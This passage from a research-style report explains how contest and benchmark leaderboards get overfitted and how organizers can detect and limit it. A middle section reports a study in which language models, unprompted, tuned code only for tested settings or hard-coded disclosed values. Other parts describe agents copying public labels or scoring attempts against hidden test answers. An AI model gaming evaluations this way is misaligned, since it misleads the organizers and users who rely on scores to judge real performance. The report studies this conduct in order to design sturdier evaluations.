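Such code is useless on the hidden wells, so here the agent's shortcut could harm only its own team. If the three visible wells had counted, the same code might have earned an excellent score. This is one competitor's experience, and Lukyanenko's team did well despite the problem. But it fits the experiments described earlier, in which agents wrote verse numbers into a speech-recognition program or copied public labels into their answers.

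### Random rules and reused inputs

An entrant can still carry out the boosting attack in a code competition without seeing any of the test inputs. The submitted program computes a random-looking label from each input and a number the entrant chose, always giving the same label for the same input and number. Each submission therefore amounts to a fixed list of random guesses.

The entrant submits the program many times with different numbers, and the final program combines the rules in the same way that Zheng's version of the attack combines lists. The gain is the same, about 12 points with 1,000 yes-or-no cases and 150 submissions. The random routers that Allouah and Duchi used in attacks on language-model benchmarks are rules of this kind.

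An organizer who reads the winning code would probably notice 150 unexplained numbers. An entrant can get the same effect on a smaller scale by training the same neural network from several random starting points and keeping the versions with the best public scores, which is harder to object to.

The attack depends on reusing the same inputs. ARC Prize points out that the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 can't be memorized, and an agent that plays a game for the first time has no stored solution to it. But if the organizer scores later submissions on the same games, entrants can still select agents that happened to do well on them.

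Stanford's fresh draws reduce this problem. Suppose the organizer has a pool of $P$ recorded cases and draws $n$ of them at random for each submission. A random rule's score then reflects only the drawn cases, while the final vote has to do well on the whole pool. By the same normal approximation as before, for a contest scored by accuracy, the vote's expected score after $k$ submissions is

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2kn}{\pi P^2}}\right).$$

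With 100 submissions all scored on the same 1,000 cases, the gap is 10 points. If the organizer scores every submission on the same 10,000 cases, the gap is 3.2 points. If each submission is scored on a fresh draw of 1,000 from those 10,000, the gap falls to 1.0 point. This also takes less computing time than using all 10,000, since each program runs on only a tenth of the cases.

This also makes honest entrants' scores noisier. Near 50% accuracy, a score on 1,000 cases has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, and two entrants' scores no longer come from the same cases. The final ranking should therefore use one large common set. Stanford's schedule included a final scoring pass after the deadline, which is a natural time to do this.

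Failures and running times still give submitters feedback and can reveal something about the private set. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report that their puzzle-solving program processes all 240 semi-private and private tasks in less than five minutes on Kaggle's hardware. If both sets are run together, a failure message can depend on the private tasks even when the score does not. An organizer can prevent this by running the private tasks separately after submissions close.

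### Programs that fit the tested settings

Even when the organizer hides the inputs, an entrant may know roughly what they look like. Gallego's August 2026 study *Gaming Without an Attacker* shows how language models can exploit such knowledge without being told to. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to speed up programs for Apple's graphics chips in 22 tasks, ten from scientific computing and twelve from cryptography.

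Each program had to work under different settings, such as grid size or the prime used in a calculation. It received these settings when it ran, so it could identify which ones the test was using. The search usually measured programs under three settings, and Gallego held back one more to test only after the search ended.

In each round, the model received the task description, the best program so far, and detailed results for every tested setting, then wrote a new version. The scoring program calculated speed as a share of what the chip could achieve, averaged it over the tested settings, and gave zero if any output was wrong. It kept the new version only if the score improved. Searches lasted 10 to 15 rounds.

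Of 65 completed searches, 53 ended with a program that was at least 5% faster than the original on the tested settings. Sixteen of these programs (30%) failed on the held-out setting, either giving wrong results or running less than 5% faster than the original. The rate is uncertain with so few cases. If the 53 results were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 44%.

Gallego sorts the failures into four kinds. The table gives an example of each, with speeds as multiples of the original program's speed.

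| What the model did | Task and model | Tested settings | Held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only the code for tested settings | Step of a cryptographic proof, Opus 4.7 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| Left an error in code that never ran | Table lookup, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| Wrote special code for a disclosed test setting | Encryption transform, GPT-5.5 | 3.92 | 4.08 |
| Chose a method that suits only the tested data | Sorting into buckets, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.87 | 1.02 |

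The proof task multiplies several functions together, and all the tested settings had two. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 wrote a fast path for two functions, which it called "the benchmark case", and left slower general code for any other number. The held-out setting had three functions, so the program used the slower code and ran at 0.90 times the original speed.

Code can overfit to the tested setting without any visible check for it. On a task in binary arithmetic, Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine to use small lookup tables. In the tested setting, which used the routine three times per thread, the program became 2.10 times faster. The held-out setting used it 15 times per thread, which overloaded the chip's fastest memory and cut the speed to 0.34 times the original. The model did not mention the held-out kind of arithmetic in any of its ten rounds of reasoning.

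Programs for the lookup task had to work with either of two primes, but the search tested only one. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote code for both, but in the code for the untested prime, a constant of several billion was off by 5. The search never ran that code, so its results could not have revealed the mistake. GPT-5.5 wrote the correct constant, and its program was 46 times faster on the tested settings and 27 times faster on the held-out one.

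The task description for the encryption transform listed two possible values for one number, "3329 or 8380417". The search tested only 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote separate fast code for each value, so the program passed the held-out test easily. The test therefore no longer showed whether the program would work well on an undisclosed setting.

In the bucket task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's method suited only the tested data, which were spread evenly over the buckets. Its program assigned each bucket to a single worker on the chip. About 38% of the held-out items fell into one bucket, so one worker had to process them one after another while the others waited. Nearly all of the gain disappeared, even though the program contained no check for particular settings.

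The 30% figure includes two harmless failures among the 16. In both, the original program already ran near the chip's limit on the held-out setting, so no program could have been much faster. The figure also leaves out four programs with special code for disclosed settings, which Gallego counted as successes. Excluding the two harmless failures and including those four programs gives 18 of 53, or 34%.

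The remaining gains, some of them large, carried over to new settings. Opus 4.7 made a program for adding points on a cryptographic curve 2.70 times faster on the tested curve and 2.71 times faster on a different one. The program read all the properties of the curve at run time and had no special code for either curve. The same search procedure therefore produced both real improvements and special treatment of the tested settings, which could not be distinguished by the scores used during the search.

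### Removing test settings from the task description

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions revealed the held-out setting by mistake. Gallego used this to run a controlled experiment. All three models worked on these three tasks again, once with the original description and once with the revealing details removed, which gave nine pairs of searches. The tests stayed the same.

With the original descriptions, four of the nine final programs had special code for the held-out setting. When the details were removed from the descriptions, none of those four model-and-task pairs produced such code. This is fairly convincing evidence that the descriptions had prompted it.

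The effect on performance is much less clear. Seven of the nine programs passed the held-out test with the original descriptions, and eight passed with the shortened ones. In the encryption task, GPT-5.5's program fell from 2.31 times the original speed to 0.68 times without the hint. Gallego presents this as a failure that the leak had hidden. But on the same task, Gemini's program rose from 0.54 times to 2.17 times, and Opus's program went from producing wrong output to running at 2.29 times the original speed. Each result comes from a single search, so chance could explain changes of this size in either direction.

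Secrecy also failed to protect a held-out value that an entrant could guess from common standards. In a task on digital signatures, GPT-5.5 wrote code for several common output lengths, including the held-out length of 32 bytes, although the task description no longer mentioned that length. The code was equally well tuned for each length and ran about 21 times faster on both the tested and the held-out settings.

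### How far the results reach

Gallego ran all the experiments on one type of chip, the Apple M1 Pro, and in the main study ran each combination of model and task only once. Results varied across three repeated searches with Opus 4.7. One gave nearly the same result as before. Another failed again, with a held-out speed of 0.89 times the original, but this time because the model had tuned the arithmetic for one prime number and neglected the other. The third didn't find a faster program at all.

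Sorting the failures also involved judgment. Gallego, the study's only author, used Claude Fable 5 to assign the categories and then reviewed them. A second AI reviewer, which had not seen those assignments, agreed on 15 of 21 programs, and on 18 when the question was simply whether a result was harmless. The hardest distinction was between a method that overfits the tested data and ordinary measurement noise.

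Most of these failures also differ from the overfitting gap defined at the start, which compares scores on cases of the same kind. Gallego deliberately held out settings of a different kind, such as another prime number. The failures still matter because the task descriptions required programs to work with whatever settings they received. If a contest promised to test only one prime number, code tuned for that number would be an acceptable solution.

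The models also got more feedback than most contests provide. They saw separate speed and correctness results for each tested setting, and every first prompt included the scoring formula. An entrant who sees only one rounded score would find it harder to tell which settings the organizer uses. The study therefore doesn't measure how often programs would fail this way in a typical code competition. But nobody had asked the models to exploit the test, so an organizer can't count on good intentions to prevent these failures.

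### Choosing test cases that entrants can't guess

These experiments support using unseen cases that differ from the practice cases in ways entrants can't list or guess, and measuring both correctness and performance on them.

Unusual sizes worked well as hidden tests. One scientific task simulated a magnetic material on grids 256, 1,024 and 2,048 cells wide, and GPT-5.5 wrote special code for these widths. On the held-out grid, whose width of 1,536 cells is not a power of two, the program ran at 0.88 times the original speed. A width of 512 would have been a worse choice because a model could easily have predicted it from the other three. In the bucket task, changing the data's distribution exposed a problem that no new size would have revealed.

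Measuring speed was just as important, because only two of the 16 failed programs gave wrong results. The other 14, including one that ran at less than a quarter of the original speed, would have passed a test that checked only correctness.

Gallego also proves a limit on what a program can gain by naming particular settings. Suppose it has special code for at most $L$ settings, the most likely setting has probability $\mu$, and the organizer draws $N$ test settings. If special code can change the score on a setting by at most $\sigma$, the expected overfitting gap is at most

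$$2\sigma L\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{N}}.$$

In Gallego's example, a program names 128 settings and the organizer tests 2,048 settings. If the organizer draws sizes from about 100,000 roughly equally likely values, the gap can be at most $0.018\sigma$. If the settings come from a short public list that the program can cover, a simulated attack produces a gap of about $0.14\sigma$, roughly eight times that limit.

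This limit doesn't apply to programs that treat whole groups of settings differently, for example by dividing all possible sizes into ranges. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely settings, Gallego found that an attack using groups gained about 47 times as much as one that named individual settings. The random rules described earlier are similar because each divides all possible inputs into two groups. Unguessable inputs therefore protect against stored answers and special cases, but the organizer still has to limit submissions or use fresh cases to protect against adaptive overfitting.

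The rule can also go too far, because a contest should not penalize a program for failing on cases it was never meant to handle. A fair contest can publish the full range of settings, such as every grid width from 100 to 4,000, then draw the test settings from that range at random and keep them secret. AIcrowd did something similar in its neural-network contest, announcing that the networks in the second phase would have 16 layers of 1,024 units instead of 32 layers of 256. Entrants could tune their programs to the new shape, but they couldn't list the random weights of the hidden networks.

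The organizer should also check that improvement is possible on the chosen cases. In the two harmless failures, the chip had almost no speed left to gain at the held-out size. Testing each candidate setting with a program known to be better would reveal this before the contest starts.

One held-out setting per task is too few to catch most problems, since a program that fails on 10% of the possible settings will pass 90% of the time. A final round on many more cases would catch most of these failures, as with the random networks described earlier.

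Rules and code reviews can't replace these tests. The proof task's description forbade models to hard-code settings. Opus 4.7 complied by writing a program that read the number of functions at run time and then checked whether it was two. Gallego recommends searching the code for such checks, because the search takes almost no effort and finds every program that explicitly tests for a known setting. But it would have missed the binary-arithmetic program that ran at a third of its original speed, because that program contained no new check.

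## Checking whether a hidden set has been overfitted

An organizer who has kept some cases private can check for overfitting during a contest or after it closes. The easiest checks use scores and run-time records the organizer already has. Rebuilding an entry from scratch takes much more work, so it makes sense only for finalists and entries that look suspicious.

### Comparing public and private scores

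The simplest check is to subtract an entry's private score from its public score. If the organizer divided the cases at random, an entry with accuracy $p$ will show a difference even without overfitting, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_{\text{pub}}}+\frac{1}{n_p}\right)},$$

where $n_{\text{pub}}$ and $n_p$ are the numbers of public and private cases.

Suppose a contest has 3,000 public and 7,000 private cases, and the public leader scores 84.0% on the public cases and 82.5% on the private ones. The difference is 1.5 points, and its standard deviation from sampling is 0.82 points. For an entry picked in advance, chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

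But the organizer picked this entry after seeing the public scores, and it ranked first partly by luck. The best of 20 unrelated and equally good entries would have a public score about 1.3 points too high by luck alone, so a gap of 1.5 points is no evidence that anyone used the feedback to fit the public set.

Comparing the leader with the same team's first submission, made before the team had any feedback, also helps. Suppose the first submission had a public score of 80.0% and a private score of 80.1%, so the team has gained 4.0 points in public and 2.4 in private. If exactly one of the two submissions is right on 10% of the cases, the difference between the gains has a standard deviation of at most 0.69 points, so the observed difference of 1.6 points is more than two standard deviations. The comparison also cancels any difference in difficulty between the public and private cases that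 affects both submissions equally. It still can't separate luck in choosing the last submission from adaptive fitting.

An organizer who checks every entry needs a stricter threshold. With 1,000 entries in this contest, flagging only differences above 3.3 points keeps the chance of any false alarm below about 5%. The boosting attack with thousands of submissions would easily exceed this threshold, but a one-point gap would go unnoticed. If each set had only 200 cases, a difference would need to be more than 7 points to stand out, even if the organizer checked only one entry.

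*MS MARCO* (2021) applied this check to a leaderboard for document search. Entrants' systems ran on 45 private queries and 5,793 public ones. On the private queries, scored with the same kind of labels as the public set, the top public system came fourth on average by one measure and third by another. With so few private queries, the random error is about 11 times as large as on the public set, so a drop of two or three places is weak evidence of overfitting. Results from a second, more thorough set of labels were also hard to interpret, because some entrants may have trained on similar labels from the year before.

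An organizer who acts on these results during the contest also leaks information about private scores. A team that receives a warning learns that its private score is low and can use that in choosing its finalists.

### Looking for different behavior on public cases

Time, memory and computation can be compared as well as scores, because a program that can't recognize the public cases should use about the same amount of each on both sets. In the 2026 White-Box Estimation Challenge, a participant noticed the submission described earlier, which used the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones.

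An organizer can calculate how unlikely such a pattern is without knowing anything about the program. Suppose it uses an unusual amount of computation on 10 of 100 networks, and all 10 turn out to be among the 50 public ones. If the program treated both sets alike, any 10 networks would be equally likely to be the unusual ones, so the probability is

$$\binom{50}{10}\bigg/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.0006,$$

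or about 1 in 1,700. An organizer who looks at many measurements on many entries should again demand much stronger evidence than this.

Causes other than overfitting can produce the same result. The public cases may have run first, on a busier machine, or with files left over from an earlier run. Running all the cases in random order, each from a clean start, removes most of these causes. The measuring tool can also be wrong. In the same forum thread, participants asked about reported faults in the software that counted computation, and AIcrowd said it would release a corrected version and re-evaluate the affected submissions before teams chose their finalists.

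This check finds some programs that a code scan would miss, because it works however the program recognizes a case. It can't find overfitting that comes from score feedback, because a program that combines random rules chosen for their public scores applies the same rules to every input and so does the same amount of work on each. A careful cheater could also evade the check by making the special code use as much computation as the ordinary code.

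The participant could spot the pattern because the contest site displayed computation records for the private networks too. Those records are feedback and can leak information about the networks, just as running times can. AIcrowd had planned a final run on new networks, which limits the effect of any leak. Organizers who intend to reuse their private cases should not show such records to participants.

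### Watching an exposed set and a protected one

When a benchmark runs for years, a hidden set that was well protected at first may slowly become known. To watch for this, ARC Prize tracks the gap between scores on its public and semi-private tasks, according to its *Official Testing Policy*. The semi-private tasks may leak over time even though the companies ARC Prize tests must agree not to retain them.

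A narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores can be a sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked. Suppose the two sets are equally difficult and models would score 70% on new tasks. Training on the published tasks raises their public score to 80%, a gap of 10 points. If the semi-private tasks then leak and models score 78% on them, the gap shrinks to 2 points because both scores are now too high.

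The gap between public and hidden scores can also narrow for harmless reasons. Two scores that approach 100% must converge, and a company may stop training on the public tasks. To distinguish these cases from overfitting, the organizer can test the same models on new tasks or on a set that has never left the organizer's computers. The second option is awkward for commercial models because testing them on the protected set exposes it.

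Differences in difficulty also make public and semi-private scores harder to compare. According to ARC Prize, the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in ARC-AGI-1 but harder in ARC-AGI-3. Even without a leak, models should therefore score higher on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private set, and a leak would widen the gap. It is safer to track the semi-private score minus the public score over time and, in every version, to investigate if the difference rises.

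ARC Prize also compares the two scores when it verifies an outside program. It accepts the result if they differ by no more than 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The 3-point limit is very strict because the semi-private and public sets have only 120 tasks each. A program with 50% accuracy that has not overfitted would exceed the limit by chance more than half the time, although matching the two sets task by task would lower that rate.

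The limits also apply regardless of which score is higher. On ARC-AGI-1, a program that scored 8 points higher on the semi-private tasks would pass, although ARC Prize expects lower scores on those tasks and a leak would produce this result.

### Rebuilding an entry from a short prompt

A good method should work again when someone else follows its description. Bertran and colleagues turned this idea into a test carried out entirely by AI agents.

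1. One agent reads the search logs, the table of results and the best training program, then describes the method in a prompt of at most 128 tokens.
2. Other agents may check this prompt for missing details, in up to four rounds.
3. A fresh agent receives only the prompt, the training data and basic code. It writes its own program, with at most three attempts and no search over settings.
4. The experimenters score the rebuilt model on the validation set, which the fresh agent never sees.

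The test flags the original model if its validation score beats the rebuilt model's by more than 5% of the rebuilt model's score. For example, it flags a model with 80% accuracy if the rebuilt version scores below about 76%.

They tried this on the 102 checkpoints from the runs in which they provoked overfitting, each marking a point where an agent reached a new best validation score. The test flagged all 38 checkpoints with a gap above 10%, which they counted as overfitted, and 6 of the other 64. Some of those six may also have been overfitted, since a checkpoint with a gap of 8% counted as not overfitted.

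The test works because the fresh agent has no validation data. It can follow an instruction such as "use this network with these settings" and get most of the benefit, but it can't repeat a gain that came from training on the validation cases. It also can't succeed on general knowledge alone, since fresh agents given an empty prompt did about as well as the original agent's first attempt and never approached the later results. In one language-modeling task, a 16-token description was enough, but performance fell sharply at 8 tokens because the description no longer included details such as the batch size.

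The perfect detection rate is less impressive than it looks. In the provoked runs, the agents typically trained directly on the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues also made several validation sets much smaller, down to 200 images for CIFAR-10, and added wrong labels to some data, which rewards memorization. The resulting gaps were large, and the fresh agents did not have the files that had produced them. A reviewer reading the code would probably have caught most of these cases too. The 38 checkpoints also came from a small number of tasks, and checkpoints from the same run tend to share code, so the 38 detections are not independent.

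The check could miss subtle overfitting in two ways. First, the overfitting may be too small to detect, since a lead of one or two points can decide a prize but is well below the threshold. Second, it may be short enough to describe in the prompt. If an agent tries 1,000 combinations of settings and keeps the one that happens to suit the validation set, the prompt can name those settings, and the rebuilt model may then keep much of the lucky advantage. However, this kind of luck is limited to about 2.6 points for 1,000 unrelated entries and 5,000 cases.

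The boosting attack should be easier to catch, though Bertran and colleagues didn't try it. To rebuild the final vote, the fresh agent would have to know which of thousands of random lists to keep, which is hard but not always impossible to fit in 128 tokens. If each token can be any of 100,000 word fragments, 128 tokens can in theory hold about 2,100 bits, enough to specify which of 2,000 lists to keep. Because the tokens can hold this much, the formal guarantee is weak. With 5,000 cases, it allows an error of 39 points, and it covers only the rebuilt model, not the original.

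Entries that have not overfitted can also fail. In the ordinary runs, where no overfitting appeared, 3 of 41 checkpoints failed with 32-token prompts, and 3 failed with 64-token prompts. The winning Kaggle entry that combined 150 models would be very hard to describe in 128 tokens, even if it worked well on new customers.

False alarms matter more when overfitting is rare. In the experiment, 37% of the checkpoints were overfitted. If only 20 of 1,000 contest entries were overfitted, the same error rates would produce 20 correct flags and about 92 false ones. A failed rebuild therefore justifies inspecting an entry or running it on new cases, but it does not justify disqualifying it.

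### Correcting for the number of models tried

Even if nobody cheats, luck can inflate the top score when a leaderboard ranks many models on the same tasks. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate the size of this effect. They draw a smaller random sample of the tasks, with repeats allowed, rank all the models on it, and measure how much better the winner does on the sample than on the full set. They average this difference over thousands of samples, then scale it down to account for the full set being larger.

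On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, the method lowers the score of the two tied leaders among 173 models from 79.2% to 78.3%. The top score on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point correction. In a test on 14 benchmarks, the leader was chosen on half of the tasks and scored again on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

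This works only for models the organizer can see. Companies can also test many versions in private and publish the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. It found that Meta tested 27 anonymous versions there shortly before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10.

*How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being convincing, since the actual number is usually unknown. The answer depends on how similar the versions are, because the best of 27 near-copies gains much less from luck than the best of 27 unrelated models.

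Let $M$ be the lead of the best of $k$ versions over a fixed competitor, with each model's score scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. If none of the versions is really better than the competitor, the chance of a lead above $m$ is at most

$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[\Phi\left(\frac{m-G}{s}\right)^{k}\right],\qquad s=\sqrt{1-\rho_w}.$$

Here $\rho_w$ is the correlation between the scores of any two versions. $G$ is the luck shared by all the leads. It is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $1+\rho_w-2\rho_b$, where $\rho_b$ is the correlation between a version's score and the competitor's. For a given $G$, the $k$th power is the chance that all $k$ leads stay below $m$, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages this chance over $G$. In the examples Yang and Chen calculate, 27 related versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

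The correlation is hard to know, even for models anyone can download. In one model family, it was 0.90 across all test questions but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking, because a small mathematics test contributed 91% of the random variation in that score. When Yang and Chen treated whole subjects as the random units instead of single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

They applied the method to 394 pairs of neighboring models from different providers on the Open LLM Leaderboard. In 391 pairs, the lead was too small to be convincing even if each provider had tested only one model. The first-place model's lead would remain convincing with up to 11 hidden versions, without any assumption about how similar they were. If the versions were as correlated as models in public families, the lead would remain convincing with 13 to 17, but not with 27.

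These corrections don't cover submissions that adapt to earlier scores, which worry contest organizers most. Xu and colleagues exclude adaptive submissions, and Yang and Chen's guarantee requires the company to fix its list of versions before it sees any benchmark results. An AI agent that writes each version in response to the last score breaks that condition. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies to report how many versions they tried and provide a record of when they fixed the list, but they note that a declared number isn't proof by itself.

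*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows an adaptive search, provided the organizer plans for it. After the search ends, the organizer freezes a shortlist, takes a pool of cases that the search never used, and splits this pool many times. In each split, one part sets each finalist's weight and the other supplies the scores. The final estimate is the average over all splits.

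The estimate is for the weighting rule, whose performance may differ a lot from the winner's. In the main experiments, the rule gives each finalist a weight proportional to $e^s$, where $s$ is its score between 0 and 1. Two finalists with scores of 0.8 and 0.7 get weights of 52% and 48%, so the result is close to a plain average of the shortlist. An organizer can measure the winner's performance more directly by scoring it once on a separate private set.

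### The dispute over MLE-bench

All these checks assume that the organizer knows which data an entry has used. With *MLE-Bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), the organizer can't be sure. Kaggle doesn't release its test answers, so the benchmark's scripts split the training data from each of 75 Kaggle contests into new training and test sets. Anyone can download these scripts and the grading program, run an agent on their own computers and send in the results.

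In *Add LoongFlow MLE-Bench Results (Open Source)*, hundredwz (2026) submitted a result for an agent called LoongFlow. Another GitHub user, AtrixTang, had read the published code and objected that the agent scored every attempt against the test answers and used that score to guide its search. AtrixTang considered this equivalent to training on the test set and asked for a separate leaderboard. A third user, JunnHuo, pointed out that nobody could tell whether entries without public code did the same. A maintainer replied that entries did not have to include source code or a full description of the method, and accepted the LoongFlow entry.

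The maintainers then added a "Known Leakage" column, which they fill in when a team itself reports using leaked test labels. That version of the table marks only two entries, LoongFlow, which won medals in 62.7% of contests, and Disarray, which won them in 77.8%. The maintainers later moved both to a separate table. A complaint on GitHub then argued that this punished the teams that had disclosed their leakage. According to the complaint, published code showed that at least two other methods in the main table also used test results, one to guide its search and one to stop as soon as it had won a medal. Only 15 of the 28 entries in the main table had published a complete program that others could check.

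Even stopping at the first medal can greatly raise an agent's medal rate. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of a medal, an agent that stopped at its first success would win a medal within 20 attempts 88% of the time. An agent that had to choose one attempt without knowing the test results might win no more than 10% of the time.

By May 2026, at least one submission included a declaration that the agent had received no information from the test set and had chosen its entries by cross-validation (warlockee, 2026, *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*). The submission reported medals in 20 of 22 easier contests (90.91%). Disarray, which the maintainers had moved out of the main table for using test results, had reported the same percentage.

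## A complete design tested at thousands of submissions

An imaginary contest has a yes-or-no task, 1,000 teams and 20,000 labeled hidden cases. Before it opens, the organizer splits the cases at random, putting 5,000 in the public set and keeping 15,000 private for the final. Teams submit programs, which the organizer runs without internet access. After each submission, the organizer says only whether the program beat the team's previous best public score, and the team has to stop after its seventh improvement. Each team names two finalist programs before the deadline. The organizer then runs the finalists once on the private cases, and those scores decide the prizes.

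Four formulas from earlier sections describe this contest. Here $k$ is the number of submissions one team makes, $m$ is the number of finalists, and each guarantee has a 5% chance of failing.

- Luck in picking the best of $k$ unrelated entries: $\sqrt{\ln k/(2\cdot 5{,}000)}$
- The original boosting attack, if the organizer reported exact scores: $\Phi\left(\sqrt{k/(5{,}000\pi)}\right)-\tfrac12$
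- The margin of error with one-bit answers and at most seven improvements: $\sqrt{\ln\left(2\binom{k-1}{6}\cdot 7/0.05\right)/(2\cdot 5{,}000)}$
- The margin of error in the final: $\sqrt{\ln(2m/0.05)/(2\cdot 15{,}000)}$

The table gives the results in percentage points. Ten thousand submissions over three months is about 110 a day. A million submissions would take almost four months at one every ten seconds.

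| | Type of figure | $k$ = 100 | $k$ = 10,000 | $k$ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luck in picking the best entry | Expected value | 2.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Boosting attack on exact scores | Expected value | 3.2 | 28.8 | 50.0 |
| One-bit answers, at most 7 improvements | Guarantee | 5.1 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| Final, one team's two finalists | Guarantee | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Final, 2,000 finalists from 1,000 teams | Guarantee | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

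### Expected values and guarantees

The first two rows estimate the average gain for an entrant who behaves in a particular way. The luck formula gives slightly high estimates, and a more exact calculation gives 1.8, 2.7 and 3.4 points. The attack row assumes that the entrant can only guess the labels and uses the simple version of the attack. Zheng's version, which also uses the unlucky lists, would gain 4.5, 37.0 and 50.0 points. Most entrants would gain far less than either, as Roelofs and colleagues found on Kaggle.

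The other three rows show limits that hold with 95% probability whatever strategy the entrant uses. Bertran and colleagues calculated the one-bit limit for 50 submissions.

At 100 submissions, the guaranteed limit on the gain from any attack is 5.1 points with one-bit answers and 29 points with exact scores. At 10,000 submissions, exact scores have no guarantee. The lower figure of 3.2 points for exact scores at 100 submissions is the gain from one known attack, so it isn't comparable to the 5.1-point limit. Comparing expected values also favors one-bit answers. An attacker who submits random lists would reach the seventh improvement after roughly 600 submissions, and a vote among the improving lists would gain only about 3 points. The attack can't grow after that because no further submissions are possible.

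The submission cap and the one-bit rule are therefore largely substitutes. If each team gets 100 submissions, exact scores add little risk, and honest teams much prefer them. With 10,000 submissions per team, the one-bit rule reduces the expected gain from this attack from 29 points to about 3.

### Two teams in the final

Suppose an honest team's program has a true accuracy of 80%. A rival's program is right 78% of the time but has to guess on a fifth of the cases, so the rival attacks those. With exact scores and 1,000 submissions, the attack raises the program's accuracy on the 1,000 doubtful public cases from 50% to 71%. This lifts its public score to 82.3%, more than 2 points ahead of the honest team. With one-bit answers, the attack adds only about 1 point, and the rival stays behind.

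In the final, the rival's program scores about 78% under either rule. If the two programs disagree on 10% of the cases, the difference between their private scores has a standard deviation of 0.26 points. The true difference of 2 points is almost eight times as large, so the honest team practically always wins.

The final protects the prizes at any $k$, but the public feedback still needs protection because teams use it to choose their finalists. Suppose an honest team has 100 versions of a program, whose true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and any two versions disagree on 10% of the cases. The version with the best public score will on average be about 0.2 points worse than the truly best one. That loss is tolerable, but a team that has spent months fitting the public set may have no good version left to choose. Reliable public results also matter if sponsors or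 journalists quote them before the final.

### One hundred accounts instead of one

If one person runs 100 accounts with 100 submissions each, the per-team limits stop working. With exact scores, the boosting attack gains 29 points instead of 3. The one-bit rule also weakens, because each account gets its own allowance of seven improvements. An attacker who pools all the improving lists and takes a vote would gain about 17 points, up from about 2 with one account. The guarantee widens from 5.1 points to 46.

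The final holds up much better. The attacker now has 200 finalists instead of two, which widens the margin of error from 1.2 to 1.7 points. Luck would raise the top score among 200 equally good, unrelated finalists by about 1.1 points, compared with 0.2 points for two. That advantage would be unfair in a close contest, but it isn't enough for random guesses to win.

Identity checks have to replace the limits per account. In the second phase of its neural-network contest, AIcrowd closed registration and froze the teams on October 2, 2026, 15 days before submissions ended. It asks winners for photo identification, proof of address and bank details. These checks make it harder to collect a prize under a false name, but they don't catch an account that only gathers scores for another team. An organizer worried about such accounts has to check identities before the first submission.

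Blum and Hardt's idea of one Ladder per leaderboard place, which ignores account histories, can also help. A strict version would report only new records for the whole contest. With 100,000 total submissions and at most 50 records, the guarantee is 21 points, no matter who owns the accounts. That guarantee is weak, and nearly every honest team would get no feedback, so this rule can't replace identity checks.

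### Ten reported criteria instead of one

Now suppose the cases are split equally among ten tasks, and the organizer answers separately for each task. If the answers are exact scores, an attacker with 100 submissions can gain 10 points instead of 3, because each task has only 500 public cases. If the organizer gives one-bit answers for every task and allows seven improvements on each, the guarantee for the overall score widens from 5.1 points to 14.6, and at 10,000 submissions from 7.4 to 22.1.

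The one-bit rule fails here because improvements on single tasks are no longer rare. The Frontier Ladder of Allouah and Duchi needs far more than 5,000 cases, so the practical replacement is to give feedback only on a weighted total of the task scores, with the weights fixed in advance.

Users may still want the ten separate task scores, and the organizer can publish them for the finalists after the contest. These scores will be much less precise than the totals, with a margin of error of 6.7 points instead of 1.9, because each task has only 1,500 private cases and the margin has to cover 20,000 scores (ten for each of 2,000 finalists). The organizer should publish the margins with the scores, or readers will mistake many chance differences between finalists for real strengths.

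### The same final set next year

The private split fails if the organizer publishes all 2,000 final scores with single-case precision and then reuses the same 15,000 cases. The worst-case margin for next year's finalists is then 80 points, too wide to be useful.

Fresh cases are the best replacement. If the organizer can't collect any for three years, it can either divide the 15,000 old cases into three sets of 5,000 and use a different set each year, or keep using all 15,000 but announce only the first three places, without scores. The table shows the margin of error for 2,000 finalists.

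| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new set of 5,000 cases each year | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| The same 15,000 cases, only the top three announced | 1.9 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

Neither option is clearly better on these figures, but dividing the cases lets the organizer publish every score, and even the labels, after each final. Announcing only three places leaves at least 997 teams without a result, and one careless forum reply about a private score would weaken the guarantee.

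The reusable holdout described by Google Research is less suitable for a final than its name suggests. It would return a finalist's public score whenever the public and private scores roughly agreed, so the public set would determine the ranking of the top entries with close scores.

ARC Prize announced that 2026 would be the last year of official Kaggle contests with ARC-AGI-2. Setting an end date in advance gives an organizer time to pay for the replacement.

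### A generator for unlimited practice cases

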